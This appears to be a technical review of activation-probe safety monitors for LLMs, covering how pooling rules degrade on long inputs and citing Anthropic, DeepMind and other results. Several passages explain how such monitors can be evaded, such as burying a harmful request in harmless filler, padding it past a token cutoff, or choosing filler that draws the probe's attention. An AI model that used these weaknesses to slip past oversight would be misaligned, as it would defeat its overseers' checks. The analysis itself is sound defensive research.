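Logistic regression and two kinds of nonlinear classifier, fitted to the same AdvBench and Alpaca activations, made the opposite mistake. They flagged between 0 and 15 of the 70 harmless requests but caught only 14 to 47 of the harmful ones. Logistic regression still ranked the requests better than the simple difference between averages did, with an AUROC between 0.799 and 0.893.

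More varied training data may help. Schwarz fitted another detector on about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, using mean pooling and correcting for how activations normally vary together. On the three models tested, it caught 66 to 68 of the 70 harmful requests and flagged 11 to 18 of the harmless ones. On a separate set of 217 pairs, it caught 81% to 85% of harmful requests and flagged 5% to 7% of harmless ones. The data, pooling and prompt format all changed together, so it isn't clear which of them produced the improvement.

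Classifiers trained directly on matched pairs did best, with AUROC between 0.980 and 0.995 on held-out pairs, so the activations contain enough information to separate these requests. However, a classifier based on word counts and trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, and adding activations to a text-only classifier did not measurably improve it. Even carefully matched requests evidently differ in wording. Another language model classified the two requests as having the same form in only 72% of pairs.

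### Detectors built on a few sparse features

Sparse-autoencoder features could make keyword reliance easier to spot. A developer who builds a detector from five such features can look up which tokens activate each one and see whether it responds to a kind of request or to a single word.

Detectors built on sparse autoencoder features are easier to inspect than ordinary probes, but that doesn't make them more accurate. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two under four difficult conditions: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Input length was not one of the conditions. Sparse features did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results.

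Neither Schwarz nor Llorente-Saguer tested sparse features on harmful intent. A feature that fires on the word "bomb" would score very well on AdvBench but would also fire on a history of the Second World War. An ordinary probe could have the same fault, but it adds up hundreds or thousands of entries, so it has more that may offset the error than a detector with only five features.

### From a short prompt to a long document

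A max-pooling probe that flags no harmless short prompts could still flag most long harmless documents, because test sets of short prompts contain very little text. If Llorente-Saguer's 750 harmless prompts average 20 tokens, they total 15,000 tokens, or 1.5% of a single million-token input. Even if the probe flagged none of these prompts, up to 1 in 5,000 harmless tokens could still cross the threshold, at 95% confidence and treating tokens as independent. At that rate, the probe would flag 0.4% of harmless 20-token prompts, 33% of 2,000-token documents and 98% of 20,000-token documents.

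Trigger words also cluster by topic. "Exploit" may never appear in a cookbook but could appear on every page of a security manual. If it occurs about once every 200 tokens and always scores above the threshold, max pooling flags about 10% of 20-token extracts from the manual and nearly every 2,000-token chapter. Schwarz's results suggest that harmless text on a sensitive topic can score high even without a single obvious trigger word. Mean pooling would flag such text too. Changing the training objective may reduce a probe's reliance on isolated words, but that needs testing on longer text.

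On long documents, the entry-by-entry maximum can also combine unrelated parts of the text. One entry might take its maximum from "build" in the first chapter and another from "explosive" in the last, giving a vector that resembles a request to build a bomb. Even without such words, the maxima grow with length, which raises or lowers the score depending on the probe's weights.

Schwarz's probes would avoid this drift only because they ignore everything after the first 64 tokens. That limit makes one of Schwarz's tests hard to interpret. The test inserted a space between every two characters of a request. Qwen 2.5 32B could still pick out the harmful request in a pair about 98% of the time, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.73. The spacing pushed every request past 64 tokens, so the probe may have done worse because of the strange spelling or because the end of the request was cut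 off. An attacker could defeat such a probe by putting a paragraph of harmless text before the request.

A long document also gives the model more context for each word. After 3,000 tokens of server documentation, "kill" may produce a very different activation from the one it produces in a ten-token prompt. The extra context could help the probe recognise a harmless use of the word, or it could make the activations less like those in the probe's training data.

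## Probes on exchanges of hundreds to thousands of tokens, in tests and in production

Three studies by researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators test probes on disguised prompts, whole conversations and live traffic, which are longer and messier than single questions. None deliberately varied input length, but each changed how the probe combines its token scores, and two give reasons for the change that involve length.

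### Two pooling rules for one set of weights

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude 3.5 models. Half of the prompts were attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The team disguised prompts with jailbreak templates (standard wrappers meant to get past a model's safeguards), ciphers and other languages. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised questions, some with disguises absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get harmful answers from a model.

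For comparison, the team trained dedicated classifiers of several sizes. The four smallest used roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the guarded model. The mean-pooling probe did worse on log-space AUROC than the smallest classifier. The moving-average probe and the suffix probe, which reads the activation at the end of an appended question, scored between the 2% and 9% classifiers.

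Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute the mean probe's poor result to dilution in long inputs. The gap between the mean and moving-average probes must come from the pooling rule, because the team fitted both in the same way and they differ only in how they turn token activations into a score.

The study doesn't report results by length, which makes the role of long inputs less certain. A 20-token question inside a 300-token jailbreak template makes up only 7% of the prompt, so dilution could cause the whole gap even if none of the inputs were very long.

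A probe fitted on averages over tokens can give erratic scores on single tokens, because single tokens vary much more than averages do. To prevent this, the team penalized large weights 100 times more strongly than in probes that read only the last token.

The attackers who wrote the test prompts were targeting other classifiers and knew nothing about these probes. An attacker who knew that the probes used a moving average might have written different prompts.

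### Scoring a conversation while it happens

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues moved from classifying prompts to classifying exchanges, which include both the prompt and the model's reply. Attackers had learned to split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model disguise its answer. A classifier that reads both sides of the conversation is more likely to recognise either tactic.

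The system checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway, so the probe must produce a score at every token. But the training data has only one label for each exchange. Suppose a harmful exchange and a harmless one share their first 500 tokens. If training applies each exchange's label to all its tokens, it pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

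Cunningham, Wei and colleagues addressed this with a smoothed score and a weighted loss. For each token, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and computes a weighted sum, as usual. During training it then averages the latest 16 token scores. If that average at position t is z_t, the loss for the exchange is

L = Σ w_t ℓ_t, with w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_j/τ)

Here ℓ_t is the ordinary logistic-regression loss at position t, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The team set τ to 1.

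If a harmless exchange had 1,000 such averages, one at +3 and the rest at −3, the high average would contribute about 6% of the loss under equal weights, and training would do little to lower it. The softmax weights raise its share to about 96%, so training would mainly lower that average. This is the right priority for a system in which a single high score can stop a conversation.

The same weights let the probe keep scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. If 900 averages are −3 and 100 are +2, the 900 low ones receive about 6% of the total weight, compared with 90% under equal weighting.

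This protection weakens with length, for the same reason that attention pooling does. If 100 averages are at +2 and the rest are at −3, the −3 averages make up half the weight once the exchange reaches about 15,000 tokens, and almost 99% at one million. Training on such an exchange would mostly raise the scores of harmless text. A smaller τ would delay the problem but make training depend on fewer positions.

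After training, the system replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe without smoothing or weighted loss let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. Windows of about 16 tokens beat both shorter and longer ones. The softmax weighting beat a loss based on the highest score so far. That loss is closer to how the system works, but its training signal passes through only one position at a time.

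The full probe, which used all layers, let through about 1.4% of attacks, and every version with fewer layers did worse. It beat a small dedicated classifier and nearly matched a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The team cut all exchanges in these tests to at most 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how the probe behaves at several hundred thousand tokens.

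### Evidence from live traffic

Anthropic's production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a cascade in which the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the two helps because they make different mistakes. On attack data, the probe's scores correlated less with the dedicated classifiers' scores than the classifiers' scores did with each other.

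(OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics rather than for attacks. Kramár and colleagues test a cascade for Gemini with two thresholds.)

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier normally scores live traffic without acting on it. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% in the original Constitutional Classifiers study. Two intermediate systems without probes flagged even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, so the probe mainly helped by reducing computation.

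Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably real attacks, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of traffic. This is strong evidence about ordinary conversations but weak evidence about long ones, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't break the rate down by length. If one exchange in 10,000 were extremely long and the system flagged every one, they would add only 0.01 percentage points to the total.

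The production system uses 40 times less compute than a single Haiku-sized classifier that reads every exchange in full. That classifier used 50% more compute than the previous generation of safeguards. An earlier cascade of two dedicated classifiers, with no probe, had already cut compute to 28% of the previous generation's. Replacing its first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute cut this to 3.5%, about a 29-fold reduction from the previous generation. The first classifier accounted for 77% of the earlier cascade's compute and passed on about 10% of traffic, whereas the probe passes on 5.5%. Removing that 77% and scaling the rest by 5.5/10 gives almost exactly the reported 3.5%.

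That arithmetic holds only if escalated exchanges are of typical length. A probe that acts on its highest smoothed score has more chances to escalate a long exchange than a short one, and the second classifier uses more compute the more tokens it reads. If 5.5% is the share of exchanges escalated, and those exchanges are on average ten times as long as the others, the second classifier reads about 37% of all tokens.

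The cascade can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses. If filler dilutes an attack enough to bring the probe's score below the threshold, the attack never reaches the second classifier. Traffic data can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows which unflagged exchanges were attacks.

Attempts by paid attackers provide some evidence about misses. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight dangerous questions. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as a method that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight, but no method that worked on all eight.

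One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, the lowest of the four systems in the paper. The earlier cascade's rate was 0.0088, from five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. But one vulnerability is too few for a reliable comparison. Even if all attempts were independent, 198,000 of them would produce at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time at the earlier cascade's rate, and about 12% of the time at the previous generation of safeguards' rate of 0.0187. The exercise shows that the system is hard to break, but not that it is harder to break than the earlier cascade. It also doesn't show whether the attackers tried very long prompts.

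### Averaging the eight highest windows

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) start from the probe's false alarms on scientific requests. They argue that existing probes rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so a harmless conversation can trigger an alarm by naming a dangerous pathogen. Their remedy has two parts, both applied only during training.

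The first part changes the pooling. The probe averages its scores over every 16-token window, as before, then takes the mean of the K highest averages and applies the loss to that mean. With K = 8, a harmful exchange should have eight high-scoring windows, and even the top eight windows of a harmless one should score low. Raising K from 4 to 8 improved the results, and raising it to 16 made them worse.

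Requiring eight windows is less strict than it sounds, because the windows overlap and eight adjacent ones cover only 23 tokens. Suppose a disease name takes up four tokens that score +19 each, in text that otherwise scores −1. Every 16-token window containing the whole name averages +4, and there are 13 such windows. The mean of the top eight is then +4, the same as the single highest window. The rule would have to use windows that don't overlap to require evidence from different parts of the conversation.

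The second part is a penalty on uneven scores, which applies only to harmless exchanges. It gives each window a weight

p_t = σ(z_t / 2)

where σ is the sigmoid function, so that high-scoring windows count more. It then computes the weighted variance of the window scores and adds 0.01 times that variance to the loss. Harmful exchanges are exempt because their evidence may lie in separate places, for example in a request and a later follow-up. When He and colleagues applied the penalty to all exchanges, results were worse than with harmless ones alone for every pooling rule and model in their chemical-weapons tests.

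He and colleagues describe the penalty as encouraging agreement among neighbouring tokens, but the formula does not depend on position, so shuffling the windows would leave the penalty unchanged. The penalty also weakens as exchanges get longer. If 16 windows score +3 and the rest −3, the weighted variance is about 2.3 in an exchange with 1,000 windows and about 0.25 in one with 10,000. The same false spike therefore gets roughly a ninth of the penalty in the longer exchange.

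Using the top eight windows and adding the penalty each raised log-space AUROC in the tests on biological weapons. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.65 for the sliding-mean probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++* to 0.79 with the top eight windows and 0.82 with the penalty as well. The three versions ranked in the same order on the other two models in the main comparison, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B.

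The main result is a 35.55% gain in the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. The paper doesn't specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. If the rate started at 50%, a relative gain would raise it to about 68%, and a gain in percentage points to about 86%.

Probe performance also depended on which activations the probe read. He and colleagues compared probes on the residual stream with probes on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, which are added to that stream in each layer. In the chemical-weapons tests, probes on the feed-forward outputs scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher on log-space AUROC than probes on the residual stream, a larger gain than the new training method produced in those tests.

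At run time, this probe also uses an exponential moving average that gives the newest value 10% of the weight. This smooths random noise about as much as averaging 19 tokens, whereas the 50% weight in the 2025 study is equivalent to averaging three. He and colleagues got steadily worse results as they raised the weight from 10% to 70%, but preliminary experiments for the 2025 study favoured 50%. The two probes differ in training method, data and models, so the best amount of smoothing evidently depends on the rest of the design.

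Keywords remained a problem. He et al. built a test of 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous agents in crossword clues, spelling corrections and similar settings. Every probe, as well as a fine-tuned classifier, did worse on this test than on the main biology tests. The new probe beat the sliding-mean probe by 0.015 on ordinary AUROC with Llama and 0.027 with Qwen. The paper reports that performance still deteriorates in long professional conversations full of technical terms, which can keep the score high for many tokens in a row. Requiring more high-scoring windows doesn't help there, because harmless expert discussion contains them too.

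### Three thousand tokens and three hundred

The study appears to test the effect of length. Its exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons average about 3,000 tokens, while its more general conversations, taken from McKenzie and colleagues, average about 300. The new probe clearly beat the sliding-mean probe on the longer exchanges, but its advantage on the shorter ones was only 0.003 to 0.011 in log-space AUROC.

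The table shows log-space AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the test sets in each group. In the softmax row, each token's weight depends on its own score.

| Pooling in training | Chemical weapons (7 test sets) | General high-stakes conversations (6 test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.557 | 0.671 |
| Softmax of the scores | 0.670 | 0.677 |
| Attention | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| Rolling windows with attention | 0.702 | 0.628 |
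| 16-token sliding mean, weighted loss | 0.789 | 0.659 |
| Top eight windows, variance penalty | 0.817 | 0.665 |

Mean pooling is far behind on the longer exchanges and slightly ahead of both window-based methods from Anthropic on the shorter ones, which is the pattern dilution would produce. The softmax-weighted loss could add to the effect. In the earlier example with 100 averages at +2 and the rest at −3, the averages at −3 hold about 1% of the weight at 300 tokens and 16% at 3,000. The top-eight rule gives them no weight at either length, so its advantage should grow with length.

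However, the two groups differ in much more than length. The weapons datasets follow detailed definitions written with expert advice, while the general ones define "high stakes" loosely. He et al. name both the loose definitions and the shorter text as likely reasons for the weaker results. The groups also differ in what the probe has to detect and in the kinds of harmless text they include.

The weapons results also vary too much among themselves for length to be the main explanation. The new probe's advantage over the sliding mean was 0.14 to 0.20 in biology but only 0.017 to 0.028 in chemistry, going by the average of the individual test sets. (The paper's text claims up to 0.079 for chemistry, which doesn't match its tables.)

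In biology, most of the gain came from the test set that compares harmful and harmless conversations about biology. On Qwen3-8B, the gain on that set was about 0.32 (calculated from the reported average), compared with 0.07 on the other set, which compares attacks with ordinary WildChat conversations. The method therefore seems to help most when harmful and harmless text share a vocabulary. Schwarz found such cases difficult even in short requests.

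Input length alone doesn't determine how well mean pooling works either. On Gemma 2, it scored above 0.95 on the first biology test, beating the new probe, but only 0.26 on the second. Averaging can work well on a long attack if the whole exchange looks strange, as it may when someone uses a cipher or an elaborate template.

Differences in length between harmful and harmless examples could also distort these comparisons. In the chemistry tests, the harmful examples come from human attackers, and many of the harmless ones are exam questions, which are probably much shorter than elaborate attacks. Any rule that scores a text by its highest-scoring windows tends to give longer texts higher scores, so it would separate the two groups partly by length. It would do worse on long harmless documents, which these tests largely lack.

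A cleaner experiment would pad the 300-token conversations with harmless text to 3,000 tokens. The subject, labels and definitions would stay the same, so any change in the ranking of the methods would come from the added text.

### When the whole conversation matters

McKenzie and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion when they tested six pooling rules on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, training a separate probe for each rule. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences among them. Max pooling and 40-token rolling windows usually did worse, and using only the last token consistently did poorly.

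Much of the disagreement with Anthropic's results comes from what these probes detect, which is whether a conversation is high-stakes. That often depends on the whole situation, whereas a single sentence can make a request for a weapon dangerous, whatever surrounds it. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues suggest that max pooling and rolling windows fail because they focus on a few intense passages and miss the wider context. These two rules did nearly as well as the others on one set of medical dialogues, possibly because particular words decide the label there.

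The study also includes a small direct test of length. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write training examples of about 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then trained attention probes on one length and tested them on the others. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. However, the range is only tenfold and ends at a few hundred tokens. More importantly, the longer examples describe the same situation in more detail, so the amount of relevant text grows with the total. The test shows that a probe can stay accurate when there is more relevant text, but not whether it stays accurate when the added text is irrelevant.

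A few hand-written prompts do test that. In one, a request for advice on harassing strangers follows a request for a travel itinerary, and the travel request lowered the probe's score. The whole prompt is a single sentence, so harmless content can lower the score of a serious request even in a short text. These examples show that the error occurs, but they are too few to estimate how often.

The travel half could lower the score in two ways. The attention probe averages over all tokens, so the travel half may dilute the score. It may also change the activations the model computes for the harmful words that follow, which no change in pooling would undo. Comparing the scores of the harmful words with and without the travel half would distinguish these effects.

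The problem can be worse with learned attention than with plain averaging. In another example, the word "jammer" received a high score, but the probe attended most to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes. An attacker who knew this could choose filler that draws the probe's attention, and would need much less of it than the amount calculated for neutral filler.

Some filler comes from the chat template, the fixed set of markers around each message a chat model receives. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused McKenzie and colleagues' data and found that these markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. The markers were identical in both classes and diluted the pooled score, so Bajwa and Poesio left them out.

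Template tokens also create a mismatch between short and long inputs. In one example, 31 of the 55 tokens belong to the template. Mean pooling over all tokens gives the template more than half the weight in that prompt's average, but the same 31 tokens would have only about 3% of the weight in a 1,000-token message. A threshold set on short prompts therefore partly reflects the template's scores, even before anyone adds filler.

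Adding labelled examples from the traffic a probe will monitor can correct some mismatches of this kind. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target datasets raised the average AUROC of McKenzie and colleagues' probes from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. The new examples differed from the synthetic training data in topic, format and style as well as length, so the contribution of length is unknown.

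McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade, which sends the inputs with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averages the model's score with the probe's. This gave better results than the probe alone and used a fraction of the compute needed to run the language model on every input. But it relies on difficult inputs scoring near the median. Under mean or attention pooling, an attack in enough harmless filler gets nearly the same score as the filler, which usually puts it among the inputs that score as clearly safe. The cascade would then send it to the language model only if it forwarded nearly every input.

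## Probes trained on short prompts and tested near one million tokens

Anthropic cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens when it tested its production probe. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results for prompts of about 900,000 tokens. They trained probes on short prompts and ran them on harmful requests buried in computer code. Some probes missed nearly every request, while others caught nearly all of them but also flagged a lot of harmless code.

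### How the team built the long prompts

The probes use activations from one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect requests whose answers would help someone attack computer systems. Kramár and colleagues trained them on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that build up to an attack over several turns.

For each design, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting values, then used a separate set of short prompts to pick the best one and set its threshold. The team used no long prompts in either step, so the tests on long prompts show how a detector behaves when it has been developed entirely on short text.

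To build each long harmless prompt, the team took a coding question from user traffic and asked Gemini to name several GitHub repositories related to it. The team then kept the repositories with permissive licences and pasted their code before or after the question until the prompt was close to Gemini's input limit. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

The team built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. To test the probes on unfamiliar requests, the team discarded the 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks whose requests also appeared in the training data.

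The position of the request affects what the test measures. Later text can't change a token's activation, so a request at the very start of a long prompt has the same activations as it would have alone. If a probe catches the request alone but misses it at the start of the long prompt, the pooling step must have caused the miss. A request at the end follows about 900,000 tokens of code, which may also change its activations. The published error rates combine all three positions, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

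### Five probes on short and long prompts

Two of the probes are linear, and the team trained both with mean pooling. One also uses mean pooling in the tests, while the other switches to a moving average.

The other three aren't strictly linear, because they pass each activation through a small neural network before scoring it. They also use several attention heads, ten by default. If y_j is the network's output for token j, the attention probe returns

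Σ_h Σ_j a_hj (v_h · y_j)

where v_h · y_j is the score that head h gives the token, and a_hj is the token's softmax weight for that head. The *hard-max* design, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, drops the softmax weights and adds up each head's highest score:

Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

With one head, this is ordinary max pooling. The team tried training a probe with the attention formula and switching to the hard max afterwards, and also tried using the hard max throughout.

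| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, hard max in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Hard max throughout | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |

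On short prompts the five probes look fairly similar. On long prompts, the two that average over the whole prompt miss attacks and the three that use a maximum raise false alarms, as expected from the arithmetic of pooling. The extra false alarms are probably due to the added code rather than to a different kind of question, because the short harmless test prompts are all about coding and the questions in the long harmless prompts come from the same collection.

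Mean pooling fails even on some short prompts. The linear mean probe missed 70.48% of short attacks modified with known jailbreaks, while the moving-average probe missed 2.95%. Many jailbreaks add text around the request, so dilution probably explains much of this gap.

False positives rise much more slowly with prompt length than they would if each token could independently cause one. If the short harmless prompts average 500 tokens, a 900,000-token prompt has 1,800 times as many chances for a false positive, and a rate of 0.3% on short prompts would rise to more than 99%. The probe that uses the hard max throughout flagged only 7.76% of the long harmless prompts, the rate that 27 times as many independent chances would produce. One likely reason is that high-scoring tokens cluster by subject.

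Training with the hard max cut false alarms on long prompts from 43.97% to 7.76%. The difference between the two formulas may explain the drop. Suppose a harmless token has a score of +5 but a softmax weight of 0.001. It adds only 0.005 to the attention probe's output, so training does little to lower its score. If the developer then switches to the hard max, the same token contributes the full 5. Training with the hard max would have lowered that score if similar tokens appeared in the short training prompts.

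Using more heads made the problem worse, since the score can then combine high values from more unrelated passages. With 20 heads and the hard max throughout, the probe flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts. (Hard-max probes also vary a lot from one random start to another, so some of this increase may be chance.)

The study's first abstract stated that "multimax addresses context length". The revised abstract fits the results better. It credits the new architectures as a group, which include a rolling-window probe with far fewer false alarms.

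### What the change of pooling shows

The two attention-trained probes in the table come from the same training procedure but use different pooling rules. The one that takes a softmax average of token scores misses 87.88% of long attacks, while the other misses none. Changing the pooling rule could not have recovered the signs of an attack if the surrounding code had erased them from the activations, so the individual token scores evidently still respond to the attack, and the softmax average dilutes that response. The linear probes' misses likewise fall from 99.13% under mean pooling to 1.73% under the moving average.

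The two probes in a pair may have different weights, because the team could have picked a different one of the 100 training runs for each pooling rule. Each rule also has its own threshold. But the team chose both the run and the threshold using short prompts, so neither choice can have adapted the probe to long ones.

The 43.97% false positive rate is a bigger problem for this argument. If the code around the attacks resembles the code in the harmless prompts, a probe with that rate would flag about 44% of the attacks even if they contained no harmful request. It flagged all of them, so the attacks score higher than harmless prompts on the whole. However, these two rates imply only that a random long attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt at least 56% of the time. They don't show that any usable threshold separates the two groups.

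In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues give missed attacks less weight when they choose thresholds, which generally makes the probes flag fewer prompts. With these settings, the attention-trained probe with the hard max flags 3.82% of long harmless prompts and misses 2.16% of long attacks. These rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.94 on long prompts, meaning that a random long attack outscores a random long harmless prompt at least 94% of the time. With softmax pooling and the same weighting, the attention probe misses 92.21% of long attacks.

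Even these figures don't prove that the request itself causes the high score. With the stricter settings, the attention-trained hard-max probe misses 24.13% of short attacks but only 2.16% of long ones. A small drop is expected because extra code can never lower a maximum. But if the code in the attacks triggered the probe as rarely as the code in the harmless prompts does, misses would fall only to about 23%, rather than to 2.16%.

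One possible explanation is that the long attacks use different requests from the short ones, which may be easier to recognise. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team also tested as detectors, each missed a slightly smaller share of long attacks than of short ones, by less than three percentage points. Another is that the surrounding code raises the scores of the request's own tokens, for example by making the request's purpose clearer to the model.

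Third, the probe may be reacting to the code. The team chose repositories related to each question, so a harmless question about web design might come with a library of buttons and menus, and a request to break into accounts with password-cracking tools. The probe could then flag the tools without responding to the request. A developer could check this by running the probe on the same repositories with the request removed. Comparing the scores of the request's tokens with and without the code would show whether the code changes them.

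The published figures don't show whether the mean-pooled probe can no longer separate the two kinds of long prompt or merely has the wrong threshold. It flags less than 1% of each kind, which is compatible with almost any AUROC between 0 and 1. Because mean pooling averages over all tokens, a lower threshold would probably help little at this length.

They also don't show where the failures begin, because there is a wide gap in length between the short attacks and the long ones.

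### Language models as detectors

The same study tested three Gemini models as detectors. Each model received a fixed set of instructions followed by a prompt, which it classified as harmful or not.

| Model | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

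Pro missed more than twice as many long attacks as Flash, but it also missed nearly twice as many short ones, so length explains little of the gap between them. Length mattered more for Flash Lite, which did better than Pro on short attacks but missed more than half of the long ones.

Using a language model as the detector doesn't guarantee good results on long prompts. Flash misses few attacks and flags less than 1% of harmless prompts, which is a better balance of errors than any of the five probes above has at its main threshold. But Flash Lite misses far more attacks than a hard-max probe does.

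In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found similar variation among language models trained as safety classifiers. They inserted harmful and harmless samples into Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 to about 32,000 words. Across 15 classifier configurations, the share of harmful inputs detected fell by about 50 percentage points on average. The loss ranged from 15 points for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard to 86 for WildGuard, which detected almost none of the harmful inputs at the longest length. The share of harmless inputs that the classifiers correctly passed changed by about one point on average.

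Chen and colleagues also controlled for two things that the Gemini results leave uncertain. They discarded any Wikipedia passage that one of their filtering classifiers marked as unsafe, so the filler was unlikely to trigger a detector by itself. They also built a second set of equally long inputs by repeating the harmful sample, so there was no harmless text to dilute it. Detection fell by 18 points on these inputs, from 85% to 68%, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, but length alone also reduces detection.

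Language models use softmax attention to weight earlier tokens, so they can be subject to the same dilution as an attention probe. In six of the classifiers, Chen and colleagues measured how much attention the harmful sample receives from the final token, where the model makes its decision. That share fell by a factor of three to five as the input grew 128-fold, while under mean pooling the share of a fixed-size sample would fall by a factor of 128. These classifiers are evidently much better than mean pooling at tracking a short passage, but many still change their answer as the input grows.

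The two studies aren't directly comparable. The Gemini prompts are over 20 times as long as the other study's, yet Flash and Pro missed no more attacks in them than in short prompts. A model's ability to use long inputs may matter more than whether it was trained as a safety classifier, but neither study tests this directly.

### Problems with the published account

Kramár and colleagues are probably mistaken in saying that attention probes flag too much on long inputs. Their attention probe flagged no long harmless prompts until they switched it to the hard max. Later in the same passage, they justify the hard max by saying that it prevents dilution, which does fit the data. *Speculative Probing* (2026), which uses MultiMax as a baseline for its own probes, also describes it as preventing dilution.

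The study's overall ranking can also mislead readers interested in long prompts. It combines error rates on nine test sets into one weighted figure, where lower is better. The attention probe misses 87.88% of long attacks but still ranks above the probe that uses the hard max throughout, with 3.53% against 5.35%. This is because long attacks are only one of the nine sets, and false alarms on ordinary prompts count for much more.

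The exact weights are uncertain because the published totals match the individual error rates only if a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 25 times as much as a missed attack, rather than the stated ten times. The weights change how the designs compare overall, but not their miss and false-alarm rates.

The linear results on cyber attacks may underestimate what a well-fitted linear probe can do. In another appendix, Kramár and colleagues tested their probe designs on 12 public datasets with a different model, Gemma-2 9B. Their linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.814, whereas ordinary logistic regression had reached 0.944 in earlier work. They attribute the gap to their training setup, which they had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters.

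Better-fitted weights are unlikely to prevent dilution in mean pooling at this length, but they might reduce the moving average's 13.55% false alarm rate. Applying a sigmoid to each token score before smoothing, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues do, might also reduce that rate.

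## Repairs compared at long lengths, and their costs

Averaging scores over a million-token prompt hides the attack, while using only the highest score flags too much harmless code. Kramár and colleagues tried four alternatives: a rolling-window probe, a probe designed by an automated search, training on long prompts, and a cascade. The first three each missed fewer than 5% of long attacks and flagged fewer than 2% of long harmless prompts. The published cascade results don't separate long prompts from short ones.

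### Attention within ten tokens

The rolling-window probe keeps the learned attention weights but makes each token compete only with its neighbours. For the window of ten tokens that ends at position t, each of the probe's ten heads computes

v̄_t = Σ e^(a_j) v_j / Σ e^(a_j), summed over j = t − 9, …, t

where a_j is a token's attention score and v_j its value. The probe then takes the maximum over all windows.

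In the earlier example, harmful tokens score +4, filler scores −1 and the threshold is 0. A single harmful token in a window of ten needs an attention advantage of only 0.81 to bring the window above the threshold, however long the input is. Under ordinary attention pooling, 50 harmful tokens among a million need an advantage of 8.5. A plain average over ten tokens would need three harmful tokens to exceed the threshold. With learned weights, however, one harmless token with a high value and a high attention score can dominate its window.

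This probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. On short prompts it missed 8.58% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless requests, so its false positive rate less than doubled at lengths near one million tokens.

These percentages come from small counts. The test set had 812 long harmless prompts and probably 231 long attacks, since nearly all the detectors' miss rates match whole numbers out of 231. On those numbers, the probe missed 7 attacks and raised 10 false alarms. Its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%.

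Much of the improvement seems to come from using windows during training. A probe trained with windows but tested with the hard max missed 1.73% of long attacks and flagged 1.85% of long harmless prompts. With the same hard max, a probe trained with attention over the whole prompt flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts. In a ten-token window, a harmless token with a high value is more likely to get enough attention weight for training to lower that value.

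Using rolling windows at run time still helps when the probe has more heads. With 20 heads, the window-trained probe flagged 6.53% of long harmless prompts under the hard max but only 1.0% under rolling windows. Results with the hard max also varied more between training runs, so Kramár and colleagues used windows at both training and run time in their later experiments.

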